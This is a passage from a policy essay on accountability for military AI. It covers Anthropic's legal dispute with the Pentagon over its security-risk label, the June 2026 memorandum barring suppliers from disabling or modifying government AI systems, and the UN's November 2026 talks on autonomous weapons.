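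The label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not the rest of the government. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

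The California lawsuit made the government give its reasons for blacklisting a company, but a lawsuit about purchasing would not normally require it to explain how it had used Claude to choose targets.

### Whether a supplier should have a say

The argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials must decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported in April. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. If Anthropic may rule out autonomous weapons, a supplier with large sales in China could rule out the defence of Taiwan.

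Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the military should make operational decisions. He says the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, and that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A company that trains a model may well know about failures its users have never seen. In the airfield case, the contractor's engineers might have known that the software often misjudged aircraft with broken transponders.

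These arguments apply differently to the two restrictions. Reliability is a question of fact, and a supplier has useful evidence about it, though the Pentagon can also run its own tests. Surveillance is more a question of law and values, on which an AI company has no special authority. Officials have a better claim to decide it, although a limit on surveillance would also restrain them.

A supplier's warning can be useful even if the supplier has no veto. Before fielding a system, the Pentagon could require the company to disclose its known limits in writing and require a named official to reply. The government would still decide whether to field it. If the system later failed in the way the company had described, an investigator would know who had read the warning, and a prosecutor could more easily show that this person knew of the danger.

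### The rule against switching systems off

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, addresses the most alarming version of the Pentagon's worry, that a company could disable a system troops are using. Agencies must ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can block the use of such a system, disable it or degrade it. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify the system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether this exception applies only to modifications. If it does, the memorandum bars companies from having an off switch even with the government's permission.

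The rule covers what a company can do, regardless of what it has promised. Using a model that runs on the supplier's computers would probably break the rule, because the supplier could cut the connection. Agencies may therefore need to run their own copies.

Lowering the battery's threshold for "hostile" was arguably a material modification, so the rule would have required an official to approve it. The investigator would then know who approved it, which is a clear benefit. But if the contractor discovered one night that the new threshold endangered friendly aircraft, it could not restore the old one without persuading an official, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to be available or to answer by a deadline. The government should make this decision, but it needs to keep an official on duty to do so.

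The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it within 30 days to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, expects these policies to become contract terms. The memorandum doesn't expressly protect reporting a fault, which is different from disabling a system, so a nervous supplier might put fewer doubts in writing.

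Critics have mostly raised other objections. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC wrote that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

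### The UN weapons talks

Diplomats and government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They can draft rules for future weapons, but they have no power to make a state explain a particular strike. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026, after all-night negotiations. The parties gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument", a deliberately vague word that could mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress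 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). In October, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly votes by majority, so opponents can't block its resolutions, but they don't have to follow them.

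Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). This criticism is a little harsh, since the parties had never before agreed to write an instrument, but any state that opposes binding rules can block them in 2028.

A binding treaty would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but she can't tell by looking at an attack drone whether an operator or the software picks its targets. Even if she examined the software and found it acceptable, an update could change it the next day. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. To show that a weapon was unpredictable, an inspector would need its test results, which the army and the manufacturer would normally hold and probably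 classify.

The UN mission that investigated Minab had no power to make the Pentagon release its own inquiry. States also don't reliably examine each other's conduct under the existing convention. Anews reports that procedural disputes kept the November conference from reviewing how the parties were carrying it out, and The News International says several meetings that week were cancelled because of Russian objections.

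A treaty could require each state to record how its weapons select targets, keep the records for a fixed number of years and investigate any attack that kills civilians. Even if a government refused to show a foreign inspector the log of a drone that hit a minibus, its own parliament, auditors and courts could ask whether the log existed. If the army had never kept one, they would have proof of a breach without seeing anything secret.
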